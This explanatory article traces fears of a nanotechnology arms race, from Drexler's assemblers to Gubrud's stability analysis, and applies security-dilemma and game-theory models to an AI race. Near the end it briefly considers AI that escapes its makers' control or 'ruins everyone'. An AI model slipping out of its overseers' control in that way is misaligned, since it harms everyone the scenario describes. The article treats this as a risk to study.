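# Racing for fear of a rival: transformative technology from the nanotechnology debate to AI

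## What did people fear about a rival getting nanotechnology first?

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, a small group of engineers, futurists and military thinkers, most of them American, argued that an advanced form of it, which nobody has yet built, would outdo every earlier military technology. They worried about accidents and terrorists. They also feared that the first state to master it could disarm all the others, and that governments which saw this coming would skimp on safety in the hurry to be first. Their debate is an early case of the more general problem of what to do about a transformative technology when each state suspects that another may get it first. Here, a transformative technology means one that could change the world's economy or balance of power about as much as industrialisation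 or nuclear weapons did.

A technology race is a contest to develop a technology first, and an arms race is a contest in the number or quality of weapons each side holds. Writers on nanotechnology expected a technology race to turn into an arms race almost at once because of how the machines would work.

### Two fields with one name

Most of what governments pay for as "nanotechnology" has little to do with this fear. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, an essay friendly to the radical side of the field, Keiper (2003) blamed scientists for much of the confusion because they used one word for two kinds of work. People usually trace both to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent moving things atom by atom. Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science coined the word about fifteen years later for work to a precision of around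 a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

The larger field is materials science. Some materials gain useful properties as very fine particles, and by 2003 companies were putting them into sunscreens, stain-resistant clothes and tennis equipment. The American government spent $116 million on nanotechnology in 1997 and about twice that in 1999. Congress then approved a National Nanotechnology Initiative with an initial budget of $422 million. The Defense Department's best-known project, a $50 million institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on lighter and stronger clothing and equipment for soldiers.

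The smaller field is molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with tiny machines that can also make more such machines. Some writers call it molecular nanotechnology, and later ones often prefer "atomically precise manufacturing". Official language did little to distinguish the two fields. The House Committee on Science's hearing charter, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), defined nanotechnology as the science of manipulating and characterising matter at the atomic and molecular level, which covers both sunscreens and self-copying machines. A growing nanotechnology budget was therefore poor evidence that a state was racing for molecular manufacturing, the technology people feared. Keiper complained that the American programme had overlooked molecular manufacturing altogether.

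### Assemblers and self-replication

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of nanotechnology for a general audience. He started from the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that reads instructions off a strand of RNA and links amino acids into a protein in the order given. Drexler took this as proof that a molecular machine can follow a programme and build complicated molecules. He argued that engineers would first learn to design their own proteins, then use protein machines to build machines from tougher materials, such as ceramic or diamond.

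He called the most capable of these machines assemblers. An assembler would hold a workpiece and bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on it, where a chemical bond would form. By repeating this, it would add a few atoms at a time. Chemists ordinarily mix substances and let the molecules bump together, so they have little control over where the next piece attaches to a large molecule. Because an assembler would have that control, it could make almost any stable structure that someone could design, including another assembler.

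Copying matters because building atom by atom is too slow unless a vast number of machines work at once. Drexler calculated that a system of one billion atoms, placing a million atoms a second, would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes. Because each copy also makes copies, the population would double every thousand seconds and exceed 68 billion after ten hours, compared with 36 copies if only the original machine made them. In under a day the machines would weigh a ton, if the raw materials lasted. The operator could then reprogramme them to make something else, and a ton of machines would produce a ton of product about as fast as they had copied themselves. Drexler's main example was a rocket engine that grows in a vat in less than a day with almost no human attention.

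The size of an arsenal normally depends on factories, skilled labour and years of production, but with assemblers it would depend mainly on designs, energy and common raw materials.

Whether assemblers can work at all is still disputed. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. He told a congressional subcommittee in 1999 that Drexler's version of nanotechnology was "just a dream", ruled out by simple facts of nature. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried. Drexler answered that Smalley was attacking a design nobody had proposed, and that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise molecular work without such fingers. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) still described the technology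 as something that does not exist and may not be feasible. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy cited the lack of consensus on feasibility as a reason to doubt how much policy research could achieve.

### How the security worry arose

In 1986, Drexler argued that a state that made the assembler breakthrough "could rapidly create a decisive military force", if not literally overnight. Assemblers, he wrote, could become abundant within days and duplicate existing weapons in better materials. Because atoms are standard parts whose behaviour engineers already understand, a state could also design new weapons long before it could build them, then build them as soon as the first assembler worked. Drexler called this "design-ahead". Rivals usually have some years to catch up between a weapon's invention and its arrival in large numbers, but on Drexler's account they would lose most of that time.

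Drexler also thought the new machines would be more useful to a conqueror than nuclear weapons. A bomb can only destroy, while very small machines could infiltrate a territory, watch its people and help to govern them. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would not even need its own population as workers. He concluded that the world must not let an oppressive state take the lead. That conclusion is natural, and it gives anyone who believes their own state is the safe one a reason to race.

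The first full story of the race appeared in 1991 in *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. The book presents several scenarios, explicitly not as predictions. In the race scenario, an isolated and rather defensive Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory, with help from large corporations. It announces the results but keeps the methods secret, which hardly slows anyone down. A French laboratory soon has an assembler based on different principles, and Europe keeps its own details secret in the name of competitiveness. The United States follows a year later with Department of Defense funding. The chapter with these scenarios is online at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies.

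None of these powers is hostile to the others, and all have been formal or informal allies for years. The trouble starts when strategists play out nanotechnology wars on paper and find more and more ways for a technologically superior power to make a safe pre-emptive move against all its opponents. Defences look possible in principle, "but not in time". Military planners have to worry about what a neighbour could do, whatever it intends, and trade disputes spoil the talks that might have helped. The technology arrives as a set of weapons systems, in the middle of an arms race among several powers, "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". The scenario ends with negotiations and development still in a close race.

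The story is fiction, and its picture of Japan reflects the trade disputes of its time, but its account of how the danger arises still applies. Nobody in the story wants a war, and the danger comes entirely from what each side thinks another could do with a lead in nanotechnology.

Admiral David Jeremiah, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took up the argument in November 1995 at the Foresight Institute's fourth conference on molecular nanotechnology in Palo Alto. In his talk, "Nanotechnology and Global Security" (Kosal 2010, *Nanotechnology*), he said that military applications of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power radically. No machine existed to test this claim, so it carried weight because of who made it. The article *Nano-tech* also quotes from the speech, in which Jeremiah feared that an uninformed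 policy maker would restrict the technology in a way that held back useful commerce and gave anyone operating outside the restrictions "an irrevocable advantage".

The wider public heard about this from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. According to the House Committee on Science's summary, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together could produce intelligent, self-replicating robots too small to see, and that these technologies threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology judged too dangerous. Many experts dismissed the essay as science fiction, but it started an argument, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* spread the same fear further in 2002. Both the essay and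 the novel drew attention to machines that escape control rather than to states that keep control of them.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in December 2002, renewed attention to rivalry between states. In its launch announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) said it wanted the technology to be used widely and productively, with "effective administration" to limit malicious uses. By April it had a list of eleven risks, which KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reported. One was that the technology's power could push two competing nations into an unstable arms race. The Center favoured an early, closely guarded, international development programme in response. Phoenix thought the matter was urgent. In an article summarised in the Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), he saw "very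 little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and possibly within one. In 1986, Drexler had estimated ten to fifty years.

### Four dangers in one list

Accident, terrorism, war between equals and domination by a single state repeatedly appeared together in these warnings. These dangers have different causes, and a measure that helps with one can make another worse.

The best-known feared accident is "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and live off the natural environment until they consume it. Drexler described it in 1986 and then spent years playing it down. By 1990 he was comparing a replicator to a car, which needs petrol and brake fluid and could not accidentally become able to run on tree sap. In 2004 he published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey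 goo' myths* (2004) reported. These arguments ease the worry about accidents much more than the worry about states, because a factory that could never survive outdoors can still make weapons.

One fear was that terrorists might deliberately build self-replicating machines that no careful engineer would build by mistake. Keiper reports that Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical uses of nanotechnology, calculated how fast hostile replicators could destroy the biosphere. In theory they could do it in under three hours, but their heat would reveal them immediately. Replicators slow enough to be nearly undetectable by their heat would need twenty months, which would leave time to organise a defence. Freitas thought it would make more sense for an attacker to choose a narrower target, such as tyre rubber or the tar that binds roads. The seriousness of the danger depends mostly on how many people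 can get the machines, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected small factories to be very easy to smuggle.

If several states reached molecular manufacturing at about the same time, each would fear falling behind, and war could break out without a terrorist attack or a laboratory accident. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* is the main analysis of this scenario, and he expected such a confrontation to be unstable.

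Domination is the opposite case, in which one state gains a decisive lead, the usual term for a technological lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Drexler's remarks about a decisive military force suggest such a lead, and *Molecular Manufacturing* describes the first country with the technology as holding immense power. Gubrud thought such a lead unlikely. War between equals requires rough parity, which domination rules out, so the two cannot happen at the same time. But people can fear both at once, as the strategists in the 1991 story do, because they are nearly level and afraid that someone is about to pull away.

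The remedies conflict. Keeping the technology inside one closely guarded project makes it hard for terrorists to get, but gives whoever runs the project enormous power. Nobody would dominate if everyone had the technology, but terrorists would have it too. The Center's list of risks included both unrestricted spread and controls so strict that they drive people to a black market.

### Preventing the race, preventing the rival, and planning for failure

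Prevention means lowering the chance that the race, or a rival's dangerous first success, happens. A treaty against assemblers would be an example. Contingency planning means preparing in advance to limit the harm if it happens anyway. Drexler's proposed "active shield", an automated defence that works like an immune system and cannot be used to attack, is an example.

"Prevention" can mean stopping the race by agreement, so that nobody feels a need to hurry, or stopping the rival by denying it materials and knowledge or by using force. *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) lists two similar goals separately among those of the Center, forestalling a new arms race and preventing a monopoly by one nation. Achieving one does not achieve the other. A state that blocks its rival and sprints ahead may well prevent the rival's success, but it makes the race worse. If it instead signs an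 agreement and keeps it, it leaves the race but may lose to a state that cheats, which was Jeremiah's point about restrictions. Any such agreement therefore needs verification, the means by which its parties check that the others keep it.

The hopeful scenario in *Unbounding the Future* combined both kinds of prevention, agreement among allies and denial of the technology to everyone else. In the Foresight Institute chapter, the industrial democracies hold the decisive lead together. They do their research in the open, so that they routinely inspect one another's work, and they tighten export rules to keep critical technology from the world's remaining dictators. The chapter does not consider the viewpoint of the states denied the technology, which would have had strong reason to start secret programmes.

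People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Drexler had already argued in 1986 that AI systems able to build better AI systems could give a state the same kind of sudden military lead as assemblers. Unlike assemblers, AI now exists, and governments and companies are spending heavily to stay ahead of specific rivals.

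## Why was a nanotechnology arms race expected to be unstable?

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, gave the fullest answer in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto in November 1997. The paper deals mainly with a standoff between states that all have assemblers and similar resources. Gubrud argued that each side would have strong reasons to start building weapons first and then to attack first. The argument also reached defence planners. Petersen and Egan quoted it at length in *Small Security* (2002), a paper for the US National Defense University.

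### Two tests from the Cold War

Gubrud judged the standoff by two standards that Cold War strategists had developed for nuclear weapons. Arms-race stability means that surging ahead in a build-up brings no significant advantage. Building more missiles, for example, gains a state little if its rival matches them and a lead of a few months hardly changes the balance. Crisis stability means that striking or mobilising first in a crisis brings no significant advantage. It holds when the victim of a first strike can still respond in a way that cancels the attacker's gain.

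Gubrud thought the Cold War was most dangerous around 1960, when intercontinental missiles cut warning times to minutes. Arsenals kept growing for decades, but by then few people believed that anyone could win a nuclear war. In his view, the arrival of a new kind of weapon had damaged stability more than the later growth in numbers. He expected assemblers to lead to a series of new kinds of weapons in quick succession.

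### A million tonnes in ten hours

Assemblers would first copy themselves, taking perhaps fifteen minutes each time, and then build a second set of machines to make the finished weapons. Gubrud thought each later stage would take minutes to hours, and the whole build-up might take as little as a day. Early systems would be slower and need special vats, purer ingredients and more energy.

Growth is exponential only in the first stage, but that stage determines how much a state can produce in later ones. A state that starts one generation late has half as many machines as its rival, so it can make about half as many weapons.

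Gubrud gave no worked example, but one can be built from his doubling time of fifteen minutes. Suppose states A and B each begin with one gram of assemblers and enough raw material for about 1.1 million tonnes of machines, and A starts an hour before B. After 40 doublings, or ten hours, A has 2⁴⁰ grams of machines and has used up its material.

| Hours since A started | A's machines | B's machines | Ratio |
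| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 grams | 1 gram | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 tonne | 66 kilograms | 16 to 1 |
| 8 | 4,300 tonnes | 270 tonnes | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 million tonnes | 69,000 tonnes | 16 to 1 |
| 10½ | 1.1 million tonnes | 275,000 tonnes | 4 to 1 |
| 11 | 1.1 million tonnes | 1.1 million tonnes | 1 to 1 |

With a doubling time of fifteen minutes, a one-hour lead is four doublings, which makes the ratio 16 to 1. More generally, a lead of L hours with a doubling time of T hours gives a ratio of 2 to the power L/T. The ratio holds until the leader runs out of material. B then halves the ratio every fifteen minutes and catches up after an hour.

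Arms-race stability fails here because a trivial difference in starting time produces a huge difference in force, and crisis stability fails because that difference doesn't last. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage might assure the success of a pre-emptive strike. At hour ten, A has a much larger advantage than that and knows it will be gone by hour eleven. If the lead were permanent, A could wait, and could threaten or bargain in the meantime. Since the lead is about to vanish, A's best time to fight any war it thinks likely is now. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack A's factories while they are still small, using whatever weapons it already has.

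In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on disarmament, summarized Gubrud's argument and treated this as a third kind of instability, which he called "early-advantage instability". He added that a false alarm could provoke violence, because a single self-copying weapon could grow into a large force and a state might attack on detecting just one.

Real rivals would be less evenly matched than A and B. One side's assemblers would copy themselves faster, or its territory would hold more raw material. Gubrud thought this inequality made the race more unstable. A state that knew it was weaker might start early and in secret, then feel compelled to use its advantage once the others found out. An established superpower might attack a challenger simply because the challenger was building so fast.

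### Forces already in contact

If both sides got through the build-up without a war, they would have enormous forces very close together. Gubrud thought the problem would be clearest at sea and in orbit, where no border separates opponents.

Missile submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because they could hide, so neither side could hope to destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons at once. Gubrud expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine. The oceans would fill with small armed craft from both sides, mixed together. An attacker could send its craft a coded order in advance, so that they all struck their nearest opponents at the same instant. The victim's warning could travel no faster than light, and in practice somewhat slower, so many of its craft would be lost before it reached them.

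More weapons make this worse because they sit closer together, which shortens the time a strike needs. Eight times as many craft in the same volume of water halve the average distance between neighbours. Some weapons in orbit might use beams that travel at or near the speed of light, so Gubrud considered space more dangerous than the sea. Land borders were less of a problem, because the distance from the frontier to targets in the interior stays the same however many weapons the two sides build. Even there, he expected very fast missiles to do enormous damage in the first few minutes.

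This mechanism would work even without a fifteen-minute doubling time, because two sides that built their fleets over several years would end up just as close together. But it requires both sides to let their fleets mix, and small weapons to be able to destroy most of their targets. Altmann pointed out that small devices have limited speed and range and can carry little explosive. Destroying ships, bunkers and command centres would still take tens or hundreds of kilograms of explosive, so large carriers and launchers would not disappear.

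### Hidden weapons and weapons not yet built

Gubrud also worried about sabotage devices the size of tiny insects. A state could send them into a rival's territory long before any war, to swarm over its weapons on a signal or quietly disable them at critical points. Governments have usually tolerated peacetime spying rather than treating it as grounds for a nuclear strike. But if devices can both spy and disarm, a state that finds some on its soil can't tell which they are there to do, and it may lose its weapons if it waits to find out.

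Gubrud thought such devices were one of several ways assemblers could erode confidence in nuclear retaliation. Machines could dig deep shelters for an entire population, and swarms of cheap interceptors could destroy some of the missiles in an attack. A state might build all this within days during a crisis. Although shelters are defensive, a rival would see them as preparation for a war their builder expected to survive. The obvious response is to build more nuclear weapons, which assemblers could also help with. Gubrud found it easy to imagine arsenals of millions of warheads, some of them designed to spread radiation because tiny machines are likely to be sensitive to it.

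The hardest arsenals to judge would be "virtual" ones, which exist only as designs until someone orders machines to build the weapons. A government can estimate what its rival could do next week by counting missiles, but a count of finished weapons would be almost useless if the rival could fill its warehouses in a day. Nobody outside the design office would know whether the weapons would work, either.

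Phoenix and Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology developed this part of the argument. In a 2003 article republished by the Kurzweil Library, Phoenix argued that faster weapons development leaves less opportunity for surveillance and more doubt about what an enemy will soon be able to do. He expected a temporary advantage to tempt its holder into a pre-emptive strike. The result would be either domination by one power or a series of increasingly destructive wars.

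Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, explained why the nuclear precedent gives little reassurance about a nanotechnology arms race. A nuclear programme needs large research efforts and industrial plants, which other states can track. A molecular manufacturing programme would be harder to detect, and cheap, rapid prototyping would let designers improve a weapon quickly, then make it in vast numbers overnight. More states would probably have the technology than have nuclear weapons. Treder conceded that uncertainty about a rival's strength might make governments more cautious, but he thought it could also tempt them to strike before the technology spread. In IEET's *Systems of Mass Disruption* (2007), he also expected the weapons' detectable traces to shrink and their payloads to grow.

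Treder also expected molecular manufacturing to weaken the two things he credited with preventing a third world war, fear of mutual destruction and dependence on trade. A country that can make everything it needs from local materials has less to lose from conflict with its trading partners. Gubrud had made a similar point, and added that the same machines would open up the seabed, Antarctica and space, giving states new territory to fight over just as they lost a reason to cooperate. Trade does not reliably prevent war in any case, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914. Losing it would make a crisis more likely, but would not affect whether striking first in that crisis would be an advantage.

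### The same argument without assemblers

Gubrud thought that advanced AI could lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers proved unworkable. He called it "artificial general intelligence", meaning systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that now needs a human mind. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, researchers who believed they had coined the term found out around 2005 that he had used it first.

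Gubrud reasoned that people set the pace of arms races. Engineers get tired and make mistakes, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fight. A machine with human abilities would do none of this, and its owner could make as many copies as the hardware supply allowed, without twenty years of schooling for each one. Once machines ran the mines, factories and weapons, a government could order a build-up or an attack without delay or resistance. Gubrud thought the worst case would be AI and assemblers arriving together, because AI would then speed up the design of everything assemblers could build.

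A fully automated industry could also build more of itself, though Gubrud admitted it would be much slower than assemblers. An online commenter, lorentz manifold, puts the doubling time of such an industry at around a year, judging by how long solar panels take to repay the energy used to make them. This is a rough guess, and thinner panels would shorten the time. But with a doubling time of a year, a month's head start gives an advantage of about 6 percent, and a 16-to-1 advantage requires a four-year lead. AI alone would therefore not produce the frantic race, measured in hours, that Gubrud described for assemblers.

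Other parts of his argument do not depend on fast-growing factories. AI could speed up weapons design, so a lead in weapon quality could grow quickly even if factories grew slowly. Automated forces in close contact could also react faster than any government can make decisions. Altmann (2005) surveyed more ordinary military nanotechnology in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* and singled out armed autonomous systems as a danger to military stability, without assuming that assemblers would ever exist.

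### How much depends on fifteen minutes

Energy is the first obstacle to a ten-hour race. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, assumed that replicators feeding on living matter would need about 100 megajoules per kilogram for their chemistry. If that figure holds for state A, it would need about 61 trillion watts to make 550,000 tonnes of machines in its last fifteen minutes. That is about five times humanity's total energy use in 1998, which Freitas put at about 12 trillion watts in *Nanomedicine* (1999). Even with perfectly efficient collectors, A would need to cover about 180,000 square kilometres, half the area of Germany, to get that much power from sunlight.

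Suppose A could draw on a tenth of the world's 1998 energy use, still a huge amount for one state. Its machines would stop doubling after eight and a half hours, at around 15,000 tonnes. They could then add only about 43,000 tonnes an hour, however many of them there were. If B had the same power supply, A's advantage would fall from 16 to 1 to about 4 to 1 within an hour, and to about 1.2 to 1 after five. The window would still exist, but it would open when both forces were much smaller. Shortages of materials could have a similar effect. Altmann noted that iron, copper and titanium would have to be brought in from elsewhere, while weapons made of carbon, silicon and other light elements could use materials found almost anywhere.

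Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes is optimistic. Phoenix described a tabletop factory in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), and Freitas and Merkle estimated in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a factory of that size might weigh 10 kilograms or less and need as little as twelve hours to copy itself. Hall calculated about 28 hours for a deliberately simple replicator in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. Nobody has built either machine, so these figures are no firmer than Gubrud's, but they rest on more detailed designs.

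If factories doubled every twelve hours, an hour's lead would give one side only 6 percent more manufacturing capacity. One 10-kilogram factory would take about two weeks to become more than a million tonnes of factories. The last doubling would need roughly an eighth of the world's 1998 energy use, which is still enormous but much less absurd than five times the total. Governments would have days to negotiate, but also to bomb each other's factories.

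The slower race is stable only if each side notices quickly that the other has started. A state that misses its rival's build-up for two days faces a 16-to-1 disadvantage, just as in Gubrud's version. After a week, the ratio is about 16,000 to 1. Stability depends on how long detection takes compared with how long doubling takes, so Treder's and Phoenix's worries about surveillance matter more than the exact speed of the machines. Gubrud thought that states could monitor one another for mass production of weapons if they agreed to it beforehand.

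Weapons also take time to design. Altmann thought Gubrud's timetable was implausible for the first years of molecular manufacturing, when engineers would still be learning, but conceivable once the technology was in wide use. He allowed that a military push might produce fast growth in some kinds of weapon even in the early period. Phoenix expected engineers to do most of the design work in advance and to have a working factory well under a year after the first assembler. But prototyping only shows whether a weapon works on the test range. Its owner would still have to guess how well it would work against defences the other side had kept secret, and a government might hesitate to risk its survival on that guess.

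### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

A 16-to-1 advantage is of little use if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. Gubrud was inconsistent about this. In the body of his paper, he wrote that large nuclear arsenals "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", and his only doubt was whether commanders would stay calm with their forces so exposed. In the conclusion, he wrote that "deterrence will become obsolete". The first claim is better supported, because an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to find and disable nearly all of its warheads at once, using weapons never tested in combat.

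Altmann took the threat to submarines and missiles seriously but doubted that mass shelters and interceptors would work as Gubrud described. He also expected nuclear states to build more warheads and disperse them as soon as they felt threatened, but Gubrud estimated that a large nuclear power using conventional methods would need about a decade to reach tens of thousands of warheads. Deterrence would therefore work much better against a rival whose progress was visible for years than against one that advanced by surprise.

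A first strike would also lose its appeal if defence turned out to be easier than attack. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests that the technology might be better at producing defensive weapons, which could reduce the risk from nuclear ones. Altmann saw no sign that defence would dominate, and thought destroying would remain easier than protecting. He built heavily on Gubrud's paper and thanked Gubrud for comments on parts of the book, so his support for Gubrud's argument is not fully independent.

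Even Gubrud's allies disagreed about how such a war would go. Gubrud expected it to be "inhumanly fast". Treder, in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006), thought a war between two states with molecular manufacturing could last a relatively long time and kill billions, as wars between equals have tended to do, and only a one-sided war would end quickly. His evidence, a comparison with the world wars and the Spanish conquest of the Incas, is weak. But if he was right, the first strike would not decide the war, and a government that understood this would have much less reason to attack while it was briefly ahead.

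## Why does fear of a rival make states race?

In both Gubrud's standoff and the 1991 story about Japan, each government arms because it can't be sure what the others will do, not because it wants to conquer the world. Political scientists described this pattern, which they call the security dilemma, long before anyone worried about assemblers. The steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

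### Arming without aggression

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) saw the atomic standoff of his day as the extreme form of a problem as old as human society. The problem arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. A group that fears attack gathers power to protect itself, which frightens its neighbours into gathering more power of their own.

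Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why good intentions don't solve the problem. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid German coasts and cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany aimed its fleet at Britain, but thought the British overlooked how exposed Germany already was to their navy.

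Trust between the leaders of the day doesn't remove the fear either, because they cannot bind their successors.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defending is easier, a state can offset its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can respond with one that is smaller still, and the race subsides. If attacking is easier, waiting to see what the other side does is too dangerous for either state.

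The other variable is whether offensive forces look different from defensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and a rival that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive aims. In the 1970s, submarine-launched missiles came close to being purely defensive. They could destroy cities in retaliation but were little use for finding and sinking other missile submarines, so each superpower could build more without forcing the other to respond. Land-based missiles could hit either cities or the other side's missiles, and nobody could tell by looking at them which target the owner intended.

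Jervis called a situation "doubly dangerous" when attack is easier than defence and offensive forces can't be told apart from defensive ones. He thought the danger was milder in most of history, because defence was easier even though the forces looked alike. Leaders' beliefs about whether attack is easier matter as much as the facts. In 1914, Europe's leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

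On Gubrud's assumptions, molecular manufacturing belongs in the doubly dangerous category, because the same factory could make houses or weapons and striking first would bring an advantage. AI is harder to classify. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) concede that the military and civilian uses of AI in general are nearly indistinguishable. They think a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

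Specialists also disagree about whether AI favours attack, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Some fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

### Two games that can end in the same race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps separate two reasons for racing. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

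In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers racing whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

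The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which ruins the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag to a rabbit, and leaves only if he suspects that someone else will.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

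The only change is that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places, so a state now prefers shared restraint to winning alone. If A knows that B will restrain, A restrains too, but usually A can only guess. Let p be the probability that B restrains. Restraint then gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p must be at least two-thirds.

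Even if A thinks B is 60 percent likely to restrain, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B may reason the same way. Two states can therefore end up in a race even though both want restraint and each thinks the other will probably choose it.

The two-thirds threshold is the loss from restraining alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from restraining together. A state that restrains alone gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing too, so it loses 2. If both states restrain, each gets 1 more than it would by racing alone. The threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 1). If A could survive being cheated, so that restraining alone were worth 1, the threshold would fall to a half. If instead shared restraint were worth 6, it would fall to two-fifths.

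Jervis thought that a state's fear of being the only one to hold back drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait to see and then respond. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

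Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does best by exploiting it. Jervis noted that this changes if the game repeats indefinitely, because a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. A state that wins a race permanently has no later cooperation to lose, though states might still break an agreement into small steps and check each one.

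Making a race more dangerous does not always help either. If the worst outcome is that both sides race, but each would still like to win alone, they are playing what Jervis and others call Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

### Which game is the AI race?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets the technology, and it benefits from being first. If the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both countries are likely to accelerate, even though both might be better off slowing down together. If the perceived risks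 exceed the gains, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise found that adding existential and systemic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They think a race to superintelligence could bring war between great powers, loss of control over the system, or an extreme concentration of power at home, so even the winner might regret it. In their example, shared restraint is worth 10 to each state, a shared race 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0. (Their table seems to swap the last two values.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also restrain is above one in nine, which is why they think imperfect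 verification would be good enough. But that threshold follows directly from the choice of 10, and they give no way to measure that value.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, frames the disagreement in terms of a single probability. In its model, the winner's AI either obeys its makers or ruins everyone. If winning has value W and ruin has value −D, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of ruin exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if ruin is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if ruin is nine times as bad.

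Past that point, an agreement is possible but not easy. Suppose ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good and, as in the post, losing is as bad as winning is good and the two racers are equally likely to win. At a 10 percent chance of ruin, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is certain to restrain itself. At 15 percent, the rival must be at least 63 percent likely to do so, and at 20 percent, at least about 44 percent likely. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause ruin. In a comment under the post, its writer accepts that if a loser's AI could cause ruin too, restraint might be the best choice whatever the rival did.

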